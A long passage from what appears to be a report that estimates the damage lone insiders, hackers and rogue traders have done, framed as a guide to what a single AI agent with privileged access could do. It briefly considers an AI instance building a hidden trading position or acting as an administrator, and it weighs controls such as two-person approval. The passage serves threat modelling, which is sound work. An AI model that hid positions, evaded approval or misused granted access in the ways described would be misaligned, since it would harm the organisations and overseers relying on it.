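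The limits on what each job lets a person do are more reassuring. An American arrested in Yemen in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda had worked as a labourer at five US nuclear plants. He had made threatening remarks to colleagues, which nobody seems to have reported. He could walk around the plants without an escort, but he could not enter the areas vital to their safety.

### What 49 computer saboteurs had in common

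Far more people have privileged access to a computer system than to a cockpit or a reactor. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, produced a detailed early study of how they misuse it. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002 against organisations in sectors such as telecommunications, government and banking. They took the cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and traced each one back from the first harm to when the insider had the idea. They excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information.

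About 90% of these insiders had been given administrator rights or other privileged access when they were hired. By the time of the sabotage, only 43% still had authorised access. Another 26% got in because their employers had not disabled their accounts after they left. The remaining 31% attacked after their employers had cut off their access. Former staff could still know a shared password or a colleague's login, or have created a secret account before leaving. These people were insiders only in a loose sense, since they relied mostly on knowledge from the job.

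In 61% of the cases the insider needed little technical skill, using only simple methods such as ordinary user commands. In 62% the insider had planned in advance to harm the organisation. A specific event, most often a dismissal, set off 92% of the cases, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%.

Losses ranged from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars". About a fifth of the organisations reported no financial loss, and another 42% lost $20,000 or less, so the median loss was below $20,000. About 11% lost more than $1 million. Only one loss seems to have exceeded $10 million, apparently that of a defence manufacturer. After the firm dismissed its system administrator, code he had planted deleted its production software, and the firm laid off about 80 employees as a result. As with lone attackers, a very small number of cases account for most of the damage.

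Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be representative, because many organisations never report sabotage. Some don't report it because the damage was too small to prosecute, which would make the true typical loss even lower. Others fear bad publicity and may be hiding large losses. The data are also more than twenty years old. Companies now keep much more of their work on shared systems that one administrator can reach, so an insider with the same access may well do more damage today.

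Colleagues often had some warning. Of the 49 insiders, 80% had worried somebody with their behavior beforehand, and in 97% of those cases colleagues or managers were among those who noticed. According to a later analysis from the same university, quoted by Bunn and Sagan, 97% of all the insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers. But in the original figures the 97% applies only to those who had worried somebody, so the true share appears to be nearer 78%. The worrying behavior also included lateness and arguments at work, which are far too common to identify a saboteur.

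### Three cases of computer sabotage

Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed a radio-controlled sewage system for Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia. He left the firm in late 1999, and the council then turned him down for a job. Between late February and late April 2000 he sent unauthorised radio commands to the council's pumping stations dozens of times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing fish and other wildlife. Nobody seems to have been injured.

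Boden no longer had permission to use the system, but he knew how it worked and had suitable equipment, and the system accepted his commands as if they had come from the council. The preparation window was at most a few months. The execution window was almost two months, much longer than in the other cases here, and the damage came from many separate intrusions. The case, often cited as proof that a computer attack can cause physical harm, is better evidence of what a former contractor can do than of what a stranger could do.

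The deletion of US government databases in February 2025 was much faster. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor in Washington that provided software to more than 45 federal agencies. The company dismissed both of them in an online meeting on 18 February after finding out that Sohaib had a criminal record. Both had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the company cut off Sohaib's access at about 4:50 p.m. and that he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb's account still worked, and prosecutors say he deleted a first database at about 4:56 and had deleted around 96 by 5:52, an average of one every 35 seconds. The deleted data included a Department of Homeland Security database and sensitive investigative files. The brothers therefore had only a few minutes to prepare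 the deletions, although they had already misused their access on 1 February, when Sohaib looked up a member of the public's password for Muneeb.

Accounts differ on how long the deletions took. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, gives 56 minutes, which matches the indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's May 2026 press release, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, says the brothers deleted the databases over "several hours", and Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* also says it took hours. The longer figure may include what followed, since according to the indictment Muneeb copied 1,805 files from another agency between 6:22 and 6:28 and was still working on a company laptop at 11:16 that night. The indictment's times are much more specific, so 56 minutes is probably right for the deletions themselves.

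This case is a borderline example of one person acting alone. Muneeb issued the commands from an account that only he could still access, and one person could have done all the deleting. But a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, and he was in the room talking to his brother throughout. Muneeb signed a plea deal and later tried to withdraw it, according to Sims. The indictment alleges that the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know, and that Muneeb asked it how to clear the logs, which suggests that access mattered more than expertise here too.

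Davis Lu worked as a software developer for Eaton, a power management company. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access. By August 2019 he had put code into the company's systems that made servers crash and kept colleagues from logging in. He had also written code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. Eaton disabled it on 9 September 2019, when it put him on leave. The code then locked out thousands of employees around the world.

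Prosecutors put the company's loss in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Lu's lawyers argued for a far lower figure. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. He worked alone and needed weeks or months to prepare, but the lockout happened almost at once. Once the code was in place, he didn't have to do anything more, and the company could have avoided the lockout only by finding the code before disabling his account.

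### What ended the damage

In the Germanwings and EgyptAir crashes, nobody stopped the pilot in time. A second person at the controls can help, but only with enough time and strength to undo what the first has done. On Japan Airlines flight 350, the first officer and flight engineer partly regained control from the captain, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived. The captain of EgyptAir 990 got back to his seat too late to save the aircraft. On 30 September 2026, the first officer of a Flydubai flight stabbed the captain, according to early accounts, and the aircraft lost more than half its altitude before passengers overpowered the first officer. Two off-duty pilots who happened to be on board landed it safely.

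After the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit. It relaxed the advice in 2016, and German airlines dropped the rule the next year, arguing that it did not make flights safer, partly because the cockpit door had to open more often. The rule may well have deterred some people, but the second person was often a flight attendant who could not fly the aircraft. Intervening before the flight might have worked better. Doctors had judged the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, unfit to work, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither he nor the doctors told the airline.

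Keeney and colleagues recommend that two people approve critical changes to computer systems, so that no administrator can release harmful code alone. Eaton might have caught Lu's code with such a rule. The rule is a particularly good defence against a lone insider, and could apply equally to an AI agent with an administrator's account. It is weaker against two people acting together. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of insider crimes were conspiracies. They also describe the theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage.

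Withdrawing access on time would have prevented some of the worst damage. In 1987 a man recently dismissed by the airline USAir used a staff badge he had kept to get a gun past airport security. He brought down a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight, killing all 43 people on board. The Akhters' employer cut off one twin's access but forgot the other's. But Lu had arranged for the damage to start when he lost his account, and nearly a third of the 49 saboteurs got in after their employers had disabled their access. Removing access works best if the company also changes every shared password and looks for accounts or code the person left behind. In most of the cases for which Keeney and colleagues had the information, the company had not changed the shared passwords.

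Organisations usually detected sabotage after the harm had started. Keeney and colleagues report that most noticed it only when data looked wrong or a system failed, and that people outside the security staff, including customers, discovered 71% of the incidents. Detection after the harm starts is still soon enough to stop a slow campaign. The council's contractors worked out in March 2000 that somebody was interfering with the sewage system, and police caught Boden the next month with a laptop and radio equipment in his car. At Eaton, staff traced the malicious code to Lu's user account, but only after it had locked people out.

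No published account describes anyone interrupting the Akhters' deletions, and copies elsewhere seem to have been the main limit on the loss. The company was still recording the meeting in which it had dismissed the brothers, and Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime* reports part of what they said. Muneeb expected the company to recover the databases from daily backups, but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* cites a Bloomberg report that some agencies permanently lost all public records requests made between 14 and 18 February. Another agency lost a month of requests.

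That is a real loss, but it is a small part of what the 96 databases held. The defence manufacturer that lost more than $10 million had no such protection, because its system administrator, before his dismissal, had bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes.

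## Hackers and malware authors who worked alone

A hacker without an insider's access has to find a weakness in the victim's computers. But the same weakness often exists on every other machine that runs the same software, so someone who finds it may reach far more computers than any insider could. Lone hackers have caused large losses by writing code that spreads itself and by stealing records and digital money. The people described here worked without AI agents, and the report later discusses hackers who used them.

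### Self-spreading code

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. A virus also copies itself, but usually needs somebody to open a file. In both cases, the author does the work once, and infected machines then spread the program without further effort from the author. If each infected computer passes the program to ten others, it reaches a million machines in six rounds of copying. The growth stops when the program runs out of connected machines with the right flaw, or when people disconnect and repair machines faster than it spreads.

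Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, started writing a worm in October 1988 to show how weak network security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on his appeal, he released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. He therefore spent at most about a month preparing it.

The worm spread within hours. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the first reports at 9 p.m. By early the next morning the worm had infected thousands of machines, including some at NASA and at a national laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, but it did not get into classified systems.

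Morris had not meant to crash anything. He designed the worm to usually skip machines that already had a copy, but he underestimated how often it would reach the same machine, and copies piled up until computers stopped working. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

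About three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of the UNIX operating system, but the worm could infect only two makes of machine, which limited its reach. Many sites disconnected from the network. Researchers at Berkeley published repairs for the flaws within about a day, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, so the execution window was about two days from the release, though Morris had lost control within hours.

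The worm destroyed no files, so the direct damage was lost computing and staff time. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a guess. As GAO explains, someone at MIT estimated that 10% of the machines there had been infected, and others applied that share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000. He put the total loss between $100,000 and $10 million, but the low end is too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

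ILOVEYOU, which spread on 4 May 2000, reached far more machines, since many more people were online and many offices used the same Microsoft e-mail program. It arrived as an attachment, usually from somebody the recipient knew, and opening it sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. By 6 p.m. that day, an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports covering more than 420,000 machines, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000). Melissa, a similar virus from the year before, had spread more slowly. It had come out at a weekend and mailed itself to only 50 addresses at a time.

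The program overwrote picture and music files and tried to install a password stealer, but the accounts meant to collect the passwords were shut down early in the outbreak. Most of the disruption came from the flood of messages. The US Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million of them, and parts of the department had e-mail trouble for up to six days. NASA permanently lost some files. Rhodes (2000), in *"ILOVEYOU" Computer Virus Emphasizes Critical Need for Agency and Governmentwide Improvements*, told Congress that the program had got into at least 14 federal agencies and some classified military systems but corrupted relatively few machines.

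Official warnings came too late to stop the virus. The FBI's warning centre heard about it at 5:45 a.m. and published its first notice at 11 a.m. Twelve of the 20 agencies that GAO spoke to had found out from their own users. Organisations contained the outbreak by shutting down e-mail, filtering messages and updating their antivirus software. Some filters blocked warnings that mentioned the virus by name, and at least 14 variants with different subject lines got past filters designed for the original.

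A week later Onel de Guzman, a computer student in Manila, told reporters that he might have released the program by accident. He would not say whether he had written it, according to Digital Journal's *Filipino Computer Student Surfaces In "Love Bug" Virus Case*. Twenty years later he admitted to the BBC that he had written it to steal passwords and get online for free, according to a summary by the blog NoypiGeeks. The Philippines had no law against what he had done, so prosecutors dropped the case. Investigators had also suspected a fellow student, and no court ever examined who did what, so the evidence that he worked alone is mainly his own word.

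### Stolen records

A worm does more damage the more machines it reaches, while a data thief may need to break into only one machine if it holds enough records.

In November 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the systems of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy centres, and copied its patient database. He demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from the company. He then published records and wrote to patients, asking each for €200, or €500 if they did not pay quickly. The extortion became public in October 2020. In all he published the details of about 33,000 people. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and lawyers for the victims have linked at least one suicide to the leak.

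He seems to have earned very little from the patients. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen* lists convictions for 20 counts of aggravated extortion and 20,746 of attempted aggravated extortion. If the 20 completed counts are the patients who paid, about one in a thousand did, and at the prices he set he can't have made more than about €10,000 from them. The harm to patients was far greater than that sum suggests. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021.

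The Helsinki appeal court released Kivimäki in autumn 2025, and in February 2026 it raised his sentence from six years and three months to six years and eleven months. Demokraatti's *Korkein oikeus* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused in July to hear a further appeal. He was on the run by then.

Kivimäki may not have acted alone. MTV Uutiset's *Hovioikeus antaa tänään tuomionsa Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-syytteistä* reports that during the appeal, prosecutors charged a man living in Estonia with helping in the attempted extortion of Vastaamo. They say he had used the same group of servers. The appeal court found that one party had run the server behind the break-in throughout, and described that party as "at least Kivimäki", which doesn't rule out someone else's involvement.

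It is also unclear how long he prepared. The court cited conversations from 2017 about finding sensitive data and demanding ransoms, so he may have had the idea a year before the break-in.

Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, reached far more people through a single company. PowerSchool sells software that schools across North America use to keep student records. Lane got into its network with a contractor's stolen login in about September 2024, and the records were copied in late December. On 28 December the company received a demand for 30 bitcoin, about $2.85 million, and a threat to publish the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

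PowerSchool seems to have learned of the theft from the ransom demand. It paid, but in May 2025 extortionists sent new demands to individual school districts, apparently using the same data. Lane pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. He also admitted conspiring with others to extort a telecommunications company, and it is unclear how much help he had with the PowerSchool theft.

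The PowerSchool theft covered about 2,000 times as many people as Kivimäki exposed because PowerSchool held far more people's records in one place. Some school districts found that the stolen data covered pupils who had left decades earlier. Nothing suggests that Lane was much more skilled than Kivimäki or worked much harder, so the amount of data one victim holds seems a better guide to the number of people affected than anything about the thief.

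The harm also depends on what kind of records are stolen, not only on how many people they cover. Publishing psychotherapy notes does much more damage than publishing most school records, and the man who stole fewer people's records received the longer sentence. How the data was stored also matters. A Finnish district court found that Vastaamo had kept patients' names and visit notes in plain text without adequate encryption, and convicted its former chief executive. The appeal court acquitted him in December 2025 because it thought the law had not required encryption.

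### Stolen digital money

A thief has to sell or ransom stolen records to make money from them, but cryptocurrency is already money, or close to it. Whoever has the right digital key can transfer any amount in minutes without a bank's approval, and normally nobody can reverse the transfer.

On 2 August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. He had already broken into its network, apparently after months of work, and over a few hours he authorised more than 2,000 transfers to a wallet he controlled. Bitfinex suspended trading and spread the loss across its customers, cutting their balances by about 36%.

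Spending the money was much slower. Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger, records every transfer, so investigators could see the stolen bitcoin and wait for them to move. Over about five years, about 25,000 of them, roughly a fifth, left the original wallet through a long chain of transactions meant to hide their origin. In early 2022 investigators found the keys to the rest in a file in Lichtenstein's online storage and seized about 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion. Accounts of the theft often give that figure, but it includes the rise in bitcoin's price after 2016, which was not damage he did.

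Lichtenstein's wife, Heather Morgan, helped him launder the money, so only the theft could have been the work of one person, and the evidence for that depends heavily on his own account. Prosecutors at first charged the couple only with laundering, and many people doubted that either of them was the hacker. When he pleaded guilty in 2023, he said he was the hacker, and no trial tested the claim. Prosecutors accepted it, though, and he had the keys, so it is probably true. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in November 2024.

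On 10 August 2021 somebody took a larger sum, about $610 million, from Poly Network, which let people transfer tokens between different blockchains. The attacker used a flaw in Poly Network's code to take the money from three blockchains within hours. The company behind the Tether token froze about $33 million of it. The attacker began returning the rest the next day and had given back nearly all of it within two weeks. The attacker claimed to have taken the money for fun and to keep it safe.

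That may be true, or the attacker may have realised how hard it would be to spend $610 million while thousands of people were watching the wallets. Poly Network offered a $500,000 reward and promised not to pursue the matter. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or prosecuted the case, so there is no court record and no proof that only one person was involved. The attacker's messages were in the first person, but that is weak evidence that they worked alone.

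The $610 million is a useful guide to how much one agent could take from a system before anybody reacts, but not to the final loss, which was close to zero because the thief gave the money back. An attacker who only wanted to destroy the money could have sent it to an address with no key, and the difficulty of laundering it would not have protected anyone.

### How far to trust the damage figures

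Thefts of digital money are easy to value because the ledger records how much moved and the currency has a market price. The cost of a worm is much harder to estimate, and published totals for ILOVEYOU differ by a factor of at least a hundred. GAO gave a range of $100 million to over $10 billion in testimony two weeks after the outbreak, and said it had no basis for commenting on the overall loss. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) gives $6 billion as the low end.

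Most of the large damage estimates come from two firms that sold security services, the Californian research company Computer Economics and the British consultancy mi2g. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) compared the two firms' estimates in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 estimates for 24 major incidents and chose one for each incident.

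| Attack | mi2g ($ billion) | Computer Economics ($ billion) | Johansmeyer's choice ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| ILOVEYOU | 8.75 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Code Red | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Klez | 14.89 | 0.75 | 18.9 |
| SoBig | 30.91 | 1.10 | 37 |

The two firms give the same damage figure for ILOVEYOU, but their figures for SoBig, a worm from 2003, differ by a factor of 28. It therefore seems more likely that one firm copied the other's ILOVEYOU figure than that it confirmed the figure independently. Computer Economics first put the damage from ILOVEYOU at $10 billion, then cut its estimate to about $8.7 billion, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Mobilizes Against Future Viruses*.

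Computer Economics and mi2g estimated the damage indirectly, extrapolating to the whole world with models that they kept secret. Computer Economics counted the cost of cleaning machines, restoring files and losing working time, according to an account of the Code Red worm by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Lost productivity made up $1.5 billion of its Code Red total. Canadian Underwriter's *Economic damage from Sobig virus estimated at US$7.05 billion* describes a similar method at mi2g, which combined samples of lost productivity with estimates of how many machines were affected and how much bandwidth was lost. mi2g's SoBig figure rose from $5.59 billion to $7.05 billion in two days and was about $31 billion the next month.

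Lost working time is the least reliable part of these totals. Cashell and colleagues point out that employers would have paid their staff anyway, and people who can't read e-mail for an afternoon may catch up the next day. Clean-up time also varied between organizations. The Department of Labor reported over 2,800 hours of work on ILOVEYOU, while the health service for military veterans, which received 7 million of the messages, reported about 240. A firm's estimate of the worldwide total would therefore depend heavily on which of the two it sampled.

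The number of infected machines is just as uncertain. Nextgov gives 47 million and E-Commerce Times 82 million, both without a method. Damage of $8.75 billion is plausible for 47 million computers, because it comes to about $190 each, or a few hours of somebody's time. It would be about $21,000 each for the 420,000 machines reported on the first day, which is implausibly high. Those reports were certainly incomplete, but nobody knows how many more machines were infected.

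Johansmeyer's collection of estimates doesn't settle the matter, and he is open about how much of it is guesswork. His nine estimates for ILOVEYOU run from $7.7 billion to $15.5 billion. He chose $15 billion because several sources repeat it, but he concedes that they may have copied one another. For Klez, he chose mi2g's figure because he thought mi2g was the only expert source, but Computer Economics had published an estimate about 20 times lower.

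He also discards the FBI's $80 million figure for Melissa as an outlier, because other estimates are $1.1 billion or more. That seems a mistake, because only the FBI's figure is backed by a criminal case. Melissa's author, David Smith, accepted in his guilty plea that he had caused over $80 million of damage. That figure may be a minimum, because the top band in the federal sentencing table at the time covered all losses over $80 million. Even so, the commercial estimates could easily be several times too high.

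If the ILOVEYOU estimates are inflated to a similar degree, the true cost was perhaps one or two billion dollars. That is still enormous damage for one student to cause, but it is a rough guess, and $10 billion is not an established record for one person.

### What a team adds

NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, is the best-known self-spreading program that a state built. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks, and said four of them had written parts of NotPetya. Russia denies involvement.

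The attackers broke into a company whose accounting software was used across Ukraine and sent NotPetya out through the software's updates, so they started inside thousands of organisations at once. To spread further, NotPetya used a leaked US National Security Agency tool, among other methods. It looked like ransomware, but it scrambled files so that paying could not restore them. It reached at least 65 countries.

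The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Johansmeyer calls this the most credible figure and reports a range of $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion appears to come from his own off-the-cuff remark at a conference. He excludes a study with a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. The losses of individual victims are firmer evidence. Prosecutors said three American victims together lost nearly $1 billion, and the Danish shipping company Maersk put its own loss at up to $300 million. No comparable company losses exist for ILOVEYOU. So although the headline totals for the two are similar, NotPetya very probably did much more damage.

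The team added a way in through a trusted supplier and a program built to destroy. It didn't add speed, since Morris and de Guzman also reached thousands of machines within hours. The destruction didn't necessarily need a team. Experts told GAO in 1989 that a slightly different version of Morris's worm could have erased files, or secretly altered them for weeks. Getting into the supplier is better evidence of what an organisation can do. But Lane used one stolen login to get into a supplier to thousands of schools, although he took data and didn't send out any software. Different aims may therefore explain a good deal of the gap between a lone hacker and a small state team.

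The Russian team did not keep control either. NotPetya spread back into Russia and hit companies there, including the state oil firm Rosneft.

These cases show that, after weeks or months of preparation, one person can reach computers around the world within hours. None of the six attacks directly injured anybody, as far as is known, though the Vastaamo leak caused great suffering. The two self-spreading programs mainly affected office computers and e-mail, and people could usually work around the loss. Timing also limited the harm. A health official told GAO that a disease outbreak during the ILOVEYOU disruption could have put the country's health at risk. The sewage attack in Queensland did cause physical damage, but the attacker had helped to install the system.

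These attackers also rarely kept control for long. Morris could not stop his worm once he had released it, and de Guzman lost the accounts meant to collect the stolen passwords. Stolen data is the main exception, because the victim can't take back a copy. Lichtenstein kept most of the bitcoin for over five years, but he could spend only a small part of it.

These people may not be typical, since most of them are known only because they were caught or confessed. The 2004 worm MyDoom has the highest figure in Johansmeyer's collection, $38 billion, but nobody has publicly identified who wrote it. It could have been one person or a criminal group.

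Worms on this scale have become less common. Johansmeyer lists 24 incidents between 1998 and 2024, and 14 of them happened by the end of 2004. Automatic software updates and better e-mail filters probably explain much of the decline, and criminals have also learned that extorting one company pays better than disrupting everybody. But identical software is at least as widespread as it was in 2000. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update by mistake and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

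## Frauds and unauthorised trading by one employee

CrowdStrike's faulty update could crash millions of computers because their owners already trusted the company's software. Exchanges and other banks trust a bank's trader in a similar way. They accept his orders because they expect his employer to pay, and they usually can't tell whether the employer has approved them. So one employee can commit far more money than he has, and sometimes more than his firm has.

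### How a trader can lose more than the firm owns

Most of the losses described here came from futures. The buyer of a future starts by depositing only a small share of the contract's value, called margin, but gains or loses on the full amount. If losses reduce the deposit, the exchange demands more cash, normally within a day.

Suppose a firm has capital of $100 million, which is what its owners would have left after the firm paid all its debts. One of its traders buys share-index futures worth $2 billion, 20 times the capital. If the index falls 5%, the position loses $100 million, which is all of the firm's capital.

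If nobody else knows about the loss, the trader has a reason to buy more. With his original position, he breaks even only if the index climbs back to 100, but if he doubles the position at 95, the index has to reach only 97.5. If it falls to 90, he loses another $200 million. The 10% fall has cost the firm $300 million in total, three times its capital.

An unauthorised position can last only while it stays hidden, because a manager who saw it would normally close it. The traders at Barings, Société Générale and UBS all entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, so their banks' records showed little risk.

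A trader who keeps doubling his bets after losses can also look very good at his job. Brown and Steenbeek point out in *Doubling* that the strategy tends to produce high and steady returns until a devastating loss. An employer who sees only the returns is likely to give him more money and freedom.

One employee can lose a large sum without trading futures, though futures make it faster. *Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995) notes that a trader at Daiwa Bank's New York office lost over $1 billion on US government bonds, which are among the safest investments. He hid his losses for more than ten years.

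### Four traders

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. His own trading was supposed to carry almost no risk, because he would buy on one exchange and sell the same thing at a slightly higher price on another. He also controlled the office's records. In July 1992, within days of the office opening, he set up the account in which he hid unauthorised trades. The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, according to finance minister Kenneth Clarke's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

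On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and Japanese share prices fell. Leeson bought heavily, betting on a recovery. By 23 February he held over 61,000 futures on the Nikkei share index, including about half of all outstanding contracts for March. *Not Just One Man* puts the face value of all his futures, including bond and interest-rate futures, at $27 billion. Barings' capital was about £350 million according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), or £440 million according to Kuprianov. That face value was roughly 40 to 50 times the bank's capital. The ratio overstates the risk somewhat, because much of the total was in bond futures, and bond prices usually move less than share prices.

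Leeson appears to have bet more as he lost. According to the daily record of his own positions in his final month, his net position grew as his losses grew, and he sold a little only when he was ahead. Brown and Steenbeek found that in his last months, trading in Nikkei futures on the Singapore exchange increased after prices fell but showed no clear change after they rose. This is weak evidence, much less convincing than the daily record, because price falls explained less than a tenth of the variation in trading, and other people were trading too.

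Barings sent its treasurer and a clerk to Singapore in early February to look into irregularities. The clerk could not make the accounts balance. On 23 February Leeson walked out of a meeting with him and left the country. Colleagues found the losses the next day. The losses came to £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing the positions. A Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

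Jérôme Kerviel spent several years in Société Générale's trade-processing and compliance departments before he became a junior trader in 2005. He began making small unauthorised trades that year, according to eWeek's *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted* (2008). By the end of 2007 he had made about €1.4 billion and was hiding the profit too, because its size would have revealed how much he was risking. In January 2008 he bet on a rise in European shares with futures worth almost €50 billion, more than the bank's stock-market value.

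International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that the bank identified the fraud on 18 January. The bank sold the position over three days from 21 January, while share prices were falling steeply, and put the loss at €4.9 billion. That figure is net of the hidden profit from 2007, so the bank lost more than €6 billion on the January bet.

Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, funds that investors buy and sell like shares, for UBS in London. His desk's limit on net overnight positions was $50 million, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012). Prosecutors told his trial that he had at one point put almost $12 billion at risk. He had been concealing trades since December 2008, but on a much smaller scale until June 2011. In August 2011 he asked the bank's accountants to leave items worth $1.6 billion out of the desk's reported profit and loss, and a junior accountant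 let him. On 14 September he explained what he had done in an email to an accountant at the bank. UBS closed the positions and lost $2.3 billion. A jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

Yasuo Hamanaka was the chief copper trader at Sumitomo Corporation, a Japanese trading company. He concealed losses for about ten years while buying so much copper that he could influence the world price. Other dealers called him Mr Five Percent, after the share of the world's copper trade they thought he handled. He confessed in June 1996, after British and American regulators had started asking questions and Sumitomo had taken him off the trading desk. The company first announced a loss of $1.8 billion, then raised the figure to $2.6 billion that September, after the copper price had dropped and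 the company had sold much of the position. In 1998 a Tokyo court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

Some trading losses have been larger. Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion in 2007 on trades by a desk under Howie Hubler, but the bank had authorised that desk's trading. Such a loss is evidence of a firm's bad judgement, not of how much damage one employee can do by breaking its rules.

### Years of concealment, weeks of loss

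| Trader | Concealment | Largest known position | Period in which most of the loss arose | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson, Barings | Over two and a half years | $27 billion | About three weeks | £827 million |
| Kerviel, Société Générale | Up to three years | Almost €50 billion | About three weeks | €4.9 billion |
| Adoboli, UBS | Almost three years | Almost $12 billion at risk | About three and a half months | $2.3 billion |
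| Hamanaka, Sumitomo | About ten years | Not established | No short period known | $2.6 billion |

According to Kuprianov, Leeson's hidden loss was £253 million on 6 February 1995, so almost 70% of the final £827 million arose in the last three weeks. About a quarter of the whole loss came on a single day, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Barings would probably have survived if it had stopped him at the end of January. Kerviel's loss was even more concentrated, since he was well in profit at the start of January 2008 and the whole loss arose that month.

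For Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli, the weeks or months of heavy loss are the better measure of the execution window, because the last round of bets did most of the damage. The earlier years count only loosely as preparation, because the three were not planning a final bet. They were hiding earlier trades, learning which excuses their colleagues would accept and, in Leeson's case, building a reputation as a star. Hamanaka's losses seem to have built up gradually, so his whole decade has to count as execution.

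A trader could lose billions in one day without years of concealment, but only if he already had a huge position when the market happened to move sharply against him. The drunken oil broker of 2009 built a huge position overnight, but his colleagues found it the next morning. Hiding a position gives the trader more time, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how far prices move in that time. On 21 January 2008 European share prices fell by about 6%, so a €50 billion position held through that day would have lost about €3 billion.

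An AI instance with a trader's account might build such a position much faster than Kerviel did. Unless its own orders were large enough to move prices, it would still have to wait for them to move, and the bank might find the position before they did.

### Whether they acted alone

People who didn't know what these traders were doing helped them a great deal. Barings sent Singapore £742 million to cover Leeson's margin payments, £521 million of it after the end of 1994. Its managers generally thought they were lending the money to clients. As Clarke told Parliament, they never asked why they seemed to be lending clients over £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million.

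The official inquiry into Barings could not establish whether Leeson acted alone. He declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. Brown and Steenbeek mention other researchers' suggestion that Barings' managers may have known about his positions and let him keep betting as their only hope of avoiding disaster. This seems unlikely for most of the period, because the managers had their own jobs and bonuses at stake and had sent someone to examine his accounts.

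The evidence on whether colleagues helped Kerviel is contradictory. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* describes an early inquiry by the bank that found no accomplice but criticised staff for not following up 93 alerts set off by his trades. Later that year the bank reported "indications of internal collusion", according to *SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice*. An employee in the department that processed trades had apparently entered fictitious trades for him. Only Kerviel stood trial. The bank's own executives had commissioned the investigation, so it was not an independent check on what senior people knew.

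Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew he was exceeding his limits and tolerated it while he made money. According to Mediapart, they denied this to investigators. In 2010 a Paris court convicted him and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld the conviction but cancelled the repayment order, because the lower court had not taken the bank's own faults into account. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the damages to €1 million.

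These rulings establish that the bank was careless, but not that it gave permission. A French labour tribunal went further in 2016, holding that the bank had known about Kerviel's excesses long before it dismissed him, but an appeal court overturned that decision in 2018. His managers may well have known that he broke some limits, but it is much harder to believe that they knowingly let a junior trader bet more than the bank was worth. If they had, he would have had less need for fictitious trades, though he might still have needed them to deceive the control departments.

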